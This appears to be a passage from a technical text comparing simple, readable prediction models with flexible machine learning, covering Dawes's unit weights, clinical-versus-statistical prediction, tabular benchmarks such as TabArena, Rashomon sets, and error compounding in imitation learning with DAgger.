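This explains why the best formula beats a person, but not why that formula should be simple. With 21 yes-or-no facts there are more than two million possible groups, and Burgess had only 3,000 men, so nearly all the groups would be empty and he couldn't look up their rates. To fill the gaps, he assumed that each favourable fact helps by the same amount. That is obviously not exactly true, but later research found that the error usually reduces accuracy surprisingly little.

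### Dawes's comparisons

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, put this to the test. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares several ways of predicting from the same facts, all but the first of them weighted sums:

- The judge is a person making the prediction unaided.
- The model of the judge uses weights that best reproduce that person's predictions, without looking at the outcomes.
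- Random weights have only their signs fixed in advance. The researchers drew 10,000 sets for each task.
- Unit weights count every standardised predictor equally.
- Regression weights come from some of the cases, and their accuracy is measured on others.
- The best weights are those that fit the whole sample most closely.

These are the correlations between prediction and outcome, averaged over the judges, their models and the random sets:

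| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, new cases | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
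| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the first task, 29 clinical psychologists read the scores of 861 patients on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and predicted whether hospitals would later diagnose neurosis or psychosis. Only five of them did better than unit weights, and none did better than regression. But unit weights also do worst against regression on this task. Regression accounts for 21 per cent of the variation in outcomes (the square of its correlation with them) and unit weights for 12 per cent, so equal weighting loses nearly half of the variation that regression accounts for.

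The next two rows cover the same 90 graduate students at Illinois. The judges were 80 other students there and 41 at Oregon, who predicted the 90 students' first-year grades from ten facts, including test scores, college grades and ratings of personality. None of the judges beat unit weights. Because both rows use the same students and outcomes, they count as one test of the formulas, and the table contains only four such tests.

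The fourth task was to predict which graduate students in the Oregon psychology department the faculty would later rate highly. An equally weighted combination of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although that figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

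In the artificial ellipse case, experimenters calculated each ellipse's value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, so no weighted sum of the three quantities can match the value exactly. Unit weights still reached 0.97, because raising any one of the quantities raises the value.

On these tasks, the judges' choice of weights contributed little beyond getting the signs right. The model of the judge beat the average judge on every task, but random weights, which are just as consistent, did about as well as the model on average and much better on the faculty ratings. This casts doubt on the first explanation for the model's advantage, which was that people have sound policies but apply them inconsistently, and that a formula keeps the policy while removing the inconsistency.

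Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average, while models of the officers classified 72 per cent correctly. Another psychologist then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72 per cent of the models now beat the officers they were modelled on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly. Dawes doesn't explain how he chose that ratio, and picking the best of several after seeing the results would overstate its accuracy.

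For the student grades, the loss can be split as before, with the best weighted sum as the standard. Unit weights scored 0.60 against a best of 0.69, a representation loss of 0.09. They have no search loss because there are no weights to find. Regression can represent the best weights, but fitting it to part of the data didn't recover them, which gave a search loss of 0.12. Both losses are probably overstated, because the 0.69 comes from weights scored on the same students they were fitted to. Unit weights still did better than regression on new students because they didn't have to be estimated from data.

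Dawes cites simulations in which regression needed 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it beat unit weights on new cases. The Illinois data had nine students per predictor and the neurosis data had 78 patients per predictor, which helps explain why regression won so clearly on the neurosis data.

### Why equal weights come so close

Put every predictor on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and do the same for the outcome. Write x for one person's list of standardised predictors, b for the best weights and u for the unit weights. Someone has already reversed any predictor that points the wrong way, so every entry in u is 1. The two formulas give each person the scores b'x and u'x, where b'x means multiplying each predictor by its weight and adding up the results. If R is the table of correlations between predictors, the covariance of the two scores is b'Ru and their variances are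 b'Rb and u'Ru. The correlation between them is therefore

b'Ru / √(b'Rb × u'Ru)

Take two predictors with a correlation of 0.3 and best weights of 0.6 and 0.3. One predictor deserves twice the weight of the other, so treating them equally looks like a serious mistake. The three quantities are:

```
b'Ru = (0.6 + 0.3) × 1.3                      = 1.17
b'Rb = 0.6² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.3)   = 0.558
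u'Ru = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3                        = 2.6
```

The two scores have a correlation of 1.17 / √(0.558 × 2.6), or 0.97. They rank people in nearly the same order.

The errors left by the best weights are uncorrelated with every predictor, because otherwise changing a weight would reduce them. The unit-weighted score can therefore predict the outcome only through its correlation with the best score, which is 0.97, and its accuracy is the best accuracy multiplied by that correlation. The best accuracy is √0.558, or 0.747, so unit weights reach 0.726. They account for 53 per cent of the variation, compared with 56 per cent for the best weights.

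Statisticians call this a flat maximum because moving the weights slightly away from their best values hardly changes accuracy. Positive correlations between predictors flatten it further, since the other predictors carry some of the information in a predictor that gets too little weight. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the same weights of 0.6 and 0.3 would give a correlation of 0.95 between the two scores instead of 0.97.

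The last step works only when one of the two formulas is optimal. Grove and Meehl mention a 1956 warning that two formulas can agree closely and still differ appreciably in accuracy. For example, if two scores correlate at 0.97 and neither is optimal, one could correlate at 0.70 with the outcome and the other anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.85.

Equal weights also work well when a formula is used in a new place. Grove and Meehl expect that if the best weights differ considerably between two clinics, an unweighted sum will do better in each clinic than the formula fitted to the other. Fitted formulas also go out of date as populations change. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay in use unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

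### When equal weights fail

Small changes to the two-predictor example are enough to make equal weighting expensive:

| Change to the example | Best weights | Unit weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Weaker predictor has the wrong sign | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Three irrelevant, uncorrelated predictors added | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| The two predictors have a correlation of −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

A wrong sign is the worst of these, but in many fields the signs are easy to get right. Dawes describes a formula for marital happiness that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they make love. Among 42 couples, the result was negative for all 12 unhappy ones and for only two of the 30 happy ones. The signs in this formula are obvious without data, but they are less obvious for, say, the inputs of a robot controller.

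Irrelevant predictors make a unit-weighted formula less accurate because they get the same weight as relevant ones, whereas regression can give them a weight near zero. The accuracy of a unit-weighted formula therefore depends heavily on who chose its predictors.

Negative correlations are harder to spot and can arise from selection. If a university admits students with weak grades only when their test scores are high, grades and scores will be negatively correlated among its students, even if they are positively correlated among applicants. Adding grades and scores then cancels much of the information in each.

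When facts interact, every weighted sum of them can fail to predict the outcome. Suppose that two yes-or-no facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false, and that the outcome occurs only when exactly one of them is true. Then neither fact alone is correlated with the outcome, and no weighted sum of the two is either. A two-level decision tree predicts the outcome perfectly, so a readable form can still capture the interaction. The interactions in the ellipses did less harm because they never reversed the direction of an effect.

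Such reversals may be uncommon in the fields that psychologists studied. In the review of 136 studies, formulas with interactions did better than those without, but most of the difference came from one very large study of the personality questionnaire. Without that study, the two kinds of formula differed by only about two percentage points in their advantage over clinicians. This is weak evidence that interactions don't matter, since researchers with a few hundred cases would have had trouble finding complicated interactions.

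### Who chose the facts

The formulas outperform experts in these studies, but they rely largely on experts to choose and record their inputs. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

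Meehl found a similar case in social work. Skilled readers rated several aspects of a client's first interview, and a crude formula combined the ratings. On 47 new cases, the formula's predictions of the client's progress correlated at 0.52 with the outcome. When the same readers predicted progress directly, they did no better than chance and didn't agree with one another.

The comparisons leave out the work of choosing and rating the facts. They also leave out any performance lost because the experts missed something useful, since both methods usually relied on what people had chosen to record.

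The low correlations also raise doubt about whether the formulas' advantage matters. A dean once dismissed a formula that had a correlation of 0.4 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee, saying that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes replied that accounting for 16 per cent of the variation is better than accounting for 4 per cent, and asked why anyone should think the other 84 per cent was predictable at all. Much of a career does depend on luck, but some of that 84 per cent might follow a pattern that even the best weighted sum cannot express. Comparisons with more flexible models are needed to find out.

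### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a table based on past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home, but the table has no entry for broken legs and still gives 90 per cent. Adding more predictors only partly solves the problem, because there are many such facts and each is too rare for past cases to show how much weight it deserves.

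Meehl accepted that people can spot these exceptions, but said someone should record how often they are right when they overrule the formula. Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on 1 per cent of Fridays. An observer who overrules the table only on those Fridays gains one percentage point of accuracy. Now suppose the observer also imagines a broken leg on another 5 per cent of Fridays. The table would have been right on 90 per cent of those and the observer is right on 10 per cent, which lowers accuracy by four points. Overall, the observer is three points less accurate than the table, despite catching every real broken leg.

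The evidence suggests that people overrule formulas too often. In one of Meehl's studies, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Those who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. In most of the 136 studies in the later review, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, so they had a chance to notice exceptions. They were still clearly more accurate than the formula in only eight of the 136.

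However, these are averages in which every case counts equally. A rule that is right more often than a doctor can still be the worse choice if its mistakes kill people and the doctor's don't. Evaluators can give worse mistakes more weight in the score, but only for outcomes they thought to include. Recht points out that judges and doctors often weigh benefits that the evaluation doesn't capture, and that the people affected care more about their own case than about the average.

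Practitioners may also give up a good formula because its mistakes look foolish. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever done better.

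## Simple models against flexible machine learning

To measure how much capability a simple model loses compared with the best unrestricted model, rather than with a person, researchers have to train a simple model and a flexible one on the same records, then test both on new cases.

### One-rule classifiers and straight lines

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested 1R, a program that predicts from a single attribute. For each attribute, 1R builds a rule that predicts the most common class for each value, or for each interval if the attribute is numerical. It then keeps the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading decision-tree method, on 16 datasets. Both programs trained on two-thirds of the cases and predicted the rest, and Holte averaged the results over 25 random splits.

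The one-attribute rules (1R) were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4's decision trees, but two datasets account for much of that gap. On chess endgames, 1R got 67.6 per cent right and C4 got 99.2. On soybean diseases, the figures were 81.0 and 97.5. On the other 14 datasets, the average gap was 3.1 points. A rule based on one vote correctly identified the party of members of the US Congress 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 for the tree.

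Holte also recorded the accuracy of the one-attribute rule that did best on the test cases. This averaged 3.6 points above 1R and 2.1 points below C4, so more than half of the 5.7-point gap came from 1R failing to pick the best rule. This split somewhat understates the loss due to the one-attribute form, because a learner can't use the test cases to choose its rule. Some of the small gaps arose because neither program learned much. In predicting whether breast cancer would return, always guessing the more common outcome was right 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 for 1R and 72.0 for C4.

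C4 also produces a decision tree, so Holte measured what a very simple form loses against a richer one that may still be readable. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, used a harder standard, the lowest published error rate for each of ten randomly chosen datasets. He compared it with the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates two classes with a weighted sum and a cutoff. His baseline was always guessing the most common class. On a diabetes dataset, the error rate was 35.0 per cent for the baseline, 22.1 per cent for the linear method and 19.8 per cent for the best method. The linear method therefore achieved 12.9 of the best method's 15.2 points of improvement, or 85 per cent, its lowest share on any of the ten datasets.

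Hand's explanation is diminishing returns. Suppose every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other predictor. The first predictor accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in the outcome, the second adds about 8 points and the third about 4, because each new predictor mostly repeats information from the earlier ones. Hand thinks modelling in general works this way, with simple methods capturing the large patterns and complicated ones working on what is left.

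His measure can hide a large difference, though. On the Segmentation dataset, where the task is to identify what a patch of an outdoor photograph shows, the baseline was wrong 76 per cent of the time, the linear method 8.3 per cent and the best method 1.4 per cent. The linear method achieved 91 per cent of the best method's improvement over the baseline, but it made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Hand acknowledges this but replies that small differences in error may not hold up in practice. Future cases may differ from the training data, the definition of a class may be arbitrary, and some errors matter more than others. Researchers also get better results from the methods they know best. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, answered that new methods can be overhyped and still be important progress.

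### Medicine, crime, families and credit

Medical studies bear out Hand's worry about researchers' skill. *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covers 71 studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and methods such as trees, random forests and neural networks. The review measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

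In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and the simple models was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.03 in AUC in either direction. In the other 137, where the risk of bias was higher, machine learning was ahead by the equivalent of raising an AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81. The machine learning methods included single classification trees, which are not among the best unrestricted models.

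*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compares the COMPAS score used in American courts with simple and flexible models, using records of about 7,200 defendants from Broward County. A logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions predicted new arrests with 66.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.4 per cent for COMPAS. A support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, reached 65.2 per cent with seven facts about each defendant. This is a weak test of what flexibility could add, because it covers only one flexible method and seven facts, and a better method or a richer record might improve accuracy.

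*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes a much more thorough test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables recorded between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams used any method they liked to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, and were scored on families whose outcomes they had not seen. The best entries accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than regressions on four variables chosen by a sociologist, so if the data contained a strong complicated pattern, none of the teams found it.

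In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, FICO, Google and several universities released about 10,000 applications for home-equity loans and asked teams to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. It sorted 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and recent credit enquiries, gave each group a small risk score, and combined the ten scores. Its accuracy was 73.8 per cent, against 73 per cent for boosted trees, which are long sequences of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The 0.8-point lead is too small to show that the readable model was better, but it makes it unlikely that the readable model was much worse.

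### How noise hides a better model

All four of these fields are noisy, which makes a real improvement look small. Suppose a simple model makes 76 units of error, 70 from noise and 6 from patterns the model misses. A flexible model that halves the 6 to 3 reduces the total by only 4 per cent, from 76 to 73, whereas without the noise it would halve the total.

The flexible model removes three units of error either way, and if each unit is a missed diagnosis, the noise doesn't make the gain less valuable. With yes-or-no outcomes, however, noise can also shrink the absolute difference. Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, whatever the recorded facts. A model that would otherwise be wrong in a share e of cases is now wrong in a share

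e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If one model would be wrong 12 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, a ρ of 0.3 raises their error rates to 34.8 and 30.8 per cent, which shrinks the gap between them from ten percentage points to four.

How noisy a task is depends on what people record. A new blood test, for example, can let a model predict part of what had been noise in a diagnosis. A readable model that performs almost as well as a flexible one on one set of inputs may therefore fall further behind on a richer set, particularly if it can use only a few inputs.

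### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Older comparisons often used poor data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. It rejected, among others, duplicates, artificial datasets and datasets whose outcomes nobody would really want to predict. Its 16 kinds of model include plain linear models and one advanced readable model, the explainable boosting machine, which is a generalised additive model with one curve per variable and a few two-variable surfaces.

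The results vary greatly across datasets. The first four rows below show AUC (higher is better), and the last four show the typical size of the error (lower is better). The last column shows the best result from any model or combination of models in the study.

| Task | Linear | Additive | Boosted trees | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Credit risk (credit-g) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
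| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Insurance costs | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,490 |
| Concrete strength | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Diamond prices | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 510 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

On diabetes, credit and insurance costs, the additive model loses almost nothing. Its error is 20 per cent above the best model's on diamond prices and 80 per cent above on airfoil noise. The airfoil task is to predict the sound a wing section makes in a wind tunnel, which depends on physics and involves little chance. On the airline data, the additive model ranks 1.4 per cent of pairs of passengers wrongly and the best model 0.4 per cent, a large relative difference even though their scores are close.

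This mostly fits the explanation from noise, with exceptions. On Amazon data about which employees should get access to which computer systems, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.842 and the best boosted trees 0.883, a wide gap for a task on which every model makes many errors. In the other direction, Holte's 1R told poisonous mushrooms from edible ones with 98.4 per cent accuracy using one attribute, because the pattern happens to be simple even though chance plays hardly any part in whether a mushroom is poisonous.

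Since 2025 the unrestricted models have improved considerably. The leaders are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. To make a prediction, such a network reads the labelled examples of the new dataset along with the case in question, without any further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the TabArena results for 99 entries as of late October 2026, including these:

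| Model | Elo rating | Average reduction in error still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains both measures. Elo depends on how often one model beats another, and a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. The last column shows how much lower the best entry's error is than the model's on each dataset, averaged over the 51 datasets. Going by the ratings, the additive model should lose to CatBoost on about 70 per cent of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98 per cent.

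RealMLP, the highest-rated model in the original 2025 study, leads the additive model by 221 points, whereas Kumo-Tabular leads the additive model by 703. As Sutton's argument would suggest, the loss from using an additive model has therefore grown in little more than a year, because only the unrestricted models improved.

The loss varies widely around the 20.6 per cent average. In the 2025 results, the best model's error (1 minus AUC) was 2.5 per cent lower than the additive model's on diabetes and 71 per cent lower on airline satisfaction. A few tasks with little noise can raise the average a great deal. The comparison also uses the best of 99 entries on each dataset, and some of these winners will have come first by luck.

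The additive models in these tables are also less readable than they sound. TabArena trains each one eight times on different parts of the data and averages the results, and the highest-rated entry combines several versions with different settings. On a dataset with hundreds of variables, a reader would have to check hundreds of curves. None of the 99 entries is a single decision tree, a rule list or a points-based scoring rule. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that scoring rules are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive ones. The best scoring rule therefore can't fit better than the best additive model of the same variables, so its representation loss is at least as large.

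*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes small trees, using a method that searches for the provably best tree, but it compares readable models only with one another. Across 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines and short formulas found by automatic search were the most accurate. Across 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no type of readable model was reliably more accurate than the others, and a dataset's properties were little help in predicting which type would be. Methods that searched for compact models took much longer to train.

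The ranking can even reverse depending on the datasets and models compared. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that explainable boosting machines outperformed XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, on one collection of numerical prediction tasks. But XGBoost is well ahead on TabArena's 13 numerical tasks, and *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that newer additive models often lag behind it. The 2026 paper also improved the accuracy of an additive model by using a foundation model to find which variables matter in combination, then adding those combinations to the additive model. However, a combination of three or more variables is much harder to plot and read than a single curve.

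### Data that change

TabArena assumes that future cases resemble the training data, which is the assumption Hand attacked. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a newer benchmark, BeyondArena, which drops this assumption for some of its 142 datasets. Some tests use cases from a later period than the training data, such as garment workers' later productivity, and others use groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country.

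If complicated models owed their advantage to details that soon change, simple ones should catch up on shifted data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that carefully tuned neural networks do best on both kinds of shifted data. In Cheng and colleagues' figures for the whole benchmark, which also contains ordinary datasets, the best entry's error is on average 29 per cent below the linear model's and 17 per cent below that of LightGBM, another version of boosted trees. So changing data do not generally make linear models the better choice. But the benchmark has no additive model, and Hand's weaker point could still be true, since a flexible model's lead can shrink without disappearing.

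### Rashomon sets

Noise explains why a flexible model may gain little, but it doesn't show that a small, readable model of equal accuracy exists. Rudin and colleagues argue for that from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind that are almost as accurate as the best one. Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the set for a family of models F as

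{ f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

where the errors are those on the training data. If θ is 0.01 and the best model is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 26 per cent of the time.

A large set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one is likely to contain a simple model. Each model can be represented as a point, with similar models close together. If the set contains a whole ball of radius r, and every complicated model has a simple one within a distance r of it, then the simple model nearest the ball's centre lies inside the ball and is therefore almost as accurate as the best model. If several separate balls of this radius fit into the set, each contains a simple model. Rudin gives the example of complicated curves that have a simpler polynomial nearby.

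The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the second assumption, because a large Rashomon set does not help if all the simple models are far from it.

Semenova and colleagues link the size of the set to noise in four steps. First, noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. A model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, per case. If chance reverses a fifth of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26 per cent of the time and the variance is 0.19. Second, this variation makes it easier for a model to fit accidents of the training data. Their bound on the gap between true and training error contains the term

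√( (2σ²/n) × log(M/δ) )

where σ² is the largest variance of any model in the set, n is the number of cases, M is the number of models in the set, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Third, analysts notice the problem when they test on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler family of models. Finally, good models make up a larger fraction of the simpler family, so an even simpler one may be easy to find.

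The researchers tested parts of this path. Adding noise to four datasets reduced the tree depth that did best on held-out data. In 19 datasets, simpler model families had a larger fraction of models that did nearly as well as the family's best. The researchers then reversed up to 25 per cent of the outcomes in 12 datasets and listed all the near-best trees of depth four. On average, their number rose with the noise. Datasets on new arrests and credit had more of these trees than clean, artificial logic puzzles.

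This supports a link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set, but the fraction of good models can mislead, because "good" means only almost as good as the best model in the same family. In the earlier example, an outcome occurs only when exactly one of two facts is true. Every tree with a single test is wrong half the time, so all these trees are equally good and the Rashomon set contains the entire family. Yet none of them is useful, and a tree with two levels is perfect. The evidence that a simple family is good enough comes from the third step, in which it matches the complicated one on held-out data.

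That step depends on the amount of data as well as on noise. With 100 times as many cases, the term above becomes ten times smaller, if nothing else changes, and a complicated model is less likely to overfit. The argument is therefore strongest for small, noisy datasets. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also notes that the theory doesn't cover outcomes that a complicated function determines without noise. Holte's chess endgames are close to that case, because the position fully determines whether White can win.

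### Pixels and text

Hand's ten datasets suggest that linear methods may lose more accuracy when the inputs come from images. On the three image datasets (patches of outdoor photographs, outlines of vehicles, and satellite measurements), the linear method's error rate is 6.9 to 7.5 percentage points above the best method's. On the other seven, the difference is at most 2.4 points. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that the ratio of error rates might be a sensible measure for reading handwritten zip codes, since handwriting changes little over time and his objections about changing data hardly apply.

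LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, trained several methods on the raw pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 more. A linear classifier got 12 per cent of the test digits wrong, while a neural network designed for images got about 1 per cent wrong. Shifting a digit slightly to one side changes many of its pixels without changing which digit it is, so a weight or threshold applied to a single pixel is not a reliable guide to the digit.

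The Rashomon argument assumes that many models are nearly equally accurate and that at least one of them is simple. For images, only the first assumption holds. Training the same image network from different random starting points usually produces many different networks with nearly equal accuracy, so the Rashomon set is large. But no simple model of the pixels, such as a small tree that tests single pixels, comes close to their accuracy.

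With text the loss can be smaller, because words already have meanings. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, used a weighted sum over words and pairs of words to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and misclassified about 9 per cent of them. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, reduced this to 4.6 per cent with a neural network that had first learned from a large amount of other text. A reader can look up the weight of any word in the linear model, but it has far too many weights to read in full, so even this less accurate model can't be checked as a whole.

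Rudin's division between noisy and noiseless problems does not quite match the division between tables and raw data. For example, predicting from a scan whether a tumour will return is a noisy problem with raw pixels as inputs. Noise limits any model's accuracy, but a short rule over individual pixels may still miss most of what the scan shows, unless someone first turns the image into quantities such as the tumour's size and shape.

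## Why a sequence of decisions can differ from a single prediction

The results on scoring rules and additive models come from one-off predictions, where a mistake on one case does not affect the next. But a policy that steers a car slightly wrong changes its own next input, and may end up in a position unlike any in its training data. Errors can therefore build up, so a form that loses little in prediction might lose a lot in control. However, a policy that acts repeatedly can also correct its earlier mistakes, which a one-off predictor can't do. Which effect is stronger depends on the task.

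### What a single mistake costs

The performance difference lemma splits the loss over a whole run into the costs of single actions. Sun, in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021), gives a short proof and credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Let π be the policy under study and π* a reference policy, such as a strong neural network. For a run of T steps without discounting, the lemma is

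J(π*) − J(π) = the sum over t = 1, …, T of E[ V*ₜ(sₜ) − Q*ₜ(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ]

Here sₜ is the state that π reaches at step t. V*ₜ(s) is the reward that the reference policy would collect from state s until the end of the run. Q*ₜ(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and then following the reference policy until the end. When π chooses a, the difference V*ₜ(s) − Q*ₜ(s, a) is the reward lost through that one action. The total loss is the sum of these single-action losses, averaged over the states that π itself reaches.

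To see why, imagine a policy that follows π for the first k steps and then switches to π*. With k = 0 this is the reference policy, and with k = T it is π. Raising k by one replaces π* with π for a single step, in a state that π has reached. The change in reward is therefore the loss from taking π's action there instead of π*'s, with π* followed afterwards in both cases. Adding up all T changes gives the gap in reward between the two policies.

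The lemma helps in judging claims about distilled policies. Suppose a tree picks the same action as a neural network in 99 per cent of recorded states. If those states were recorded while the network was in control, they may not resemble the states the tree reaches when it is in control. The disagreements may also differ greatly in how much they reduce the total reward. A disagreement has no effect at the goal of the four-cell grid, where every action is equally good, but at the edge of a cliff it could lose all future reward. A disagreement can even increase the total reward, if the tree's action is better than the network's.

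### Fatal and correctable errors

Suppose a policy has a fixed probability of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step run. If any mistake ends the run in failure, a policy that is right 99 per cent of the time completes only 37 per cent of runs, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 90 per cent. If the policy instead loses one unit of reward for each mistake and then corrects it, the expected losses per run are 1 unit and 0.1 units respectively.

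The difference grows with the horizon. Suppose the policy earns one point for each step it completes, and a fatal mistake ends the run before it earns that step's point:

| Error rate per step | Steps | Runs without a mistake | Points lost if mistakes are fatal | Points lost if each mistake costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 37.2 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 18.8 | 0.2 |

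Doubling the number of steps at the lower error rate doubles the loss from correctable mistakes but nearly quadruples the loss from fatal ones. A longer run has more chances for a fatal mistake, and an early fatal mistake loses more points.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps. In imitation learning, a learner copies the actions of an expert, which may be a person or a stronger policy. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that the expert visits, and can lose at most one unit per step. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is then at most Tε. After a disagreement, the learner may be in states it has never seen and lose up to one unit at every remaining step, or up to T units in all, so the worst-case loss is about εT².

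This bound can't be improved in general, because on some tasks the loss really does grow that fast. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from sequence prediction, where the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

One task that fits this formula is continuing the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 by reading the previous symbol and writing the other one. If the learner slips 1 per cent of the time and always reads the correct previous symbol, it makes one mistake in 100 steps on average. If it reads its own output, a single slip makes every symbol wrong until it slips again, and the formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

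### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). In the first round, the expert acts and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions. In each later round, the learner acts, and the expert provides the action it would have taken in every state the learner reached. The learner then trains again on all the examples collected so far. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

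"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. The controller set the steering five times a second from a weighted sum of the colours in a small image of the screen. When it trained only on a human player's laps, more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, which also trains on the human's steering for positions the controller itself reaches, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. Both controllers had the same linear form, so the falls in ordinary imitation were search loss and not a limit of that form.

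A similar problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The ordinary imitator never learned what to do when it was right up against an obstacle, so it often got stuck there. Controllers trained on states they had reached themselves learned to get free.

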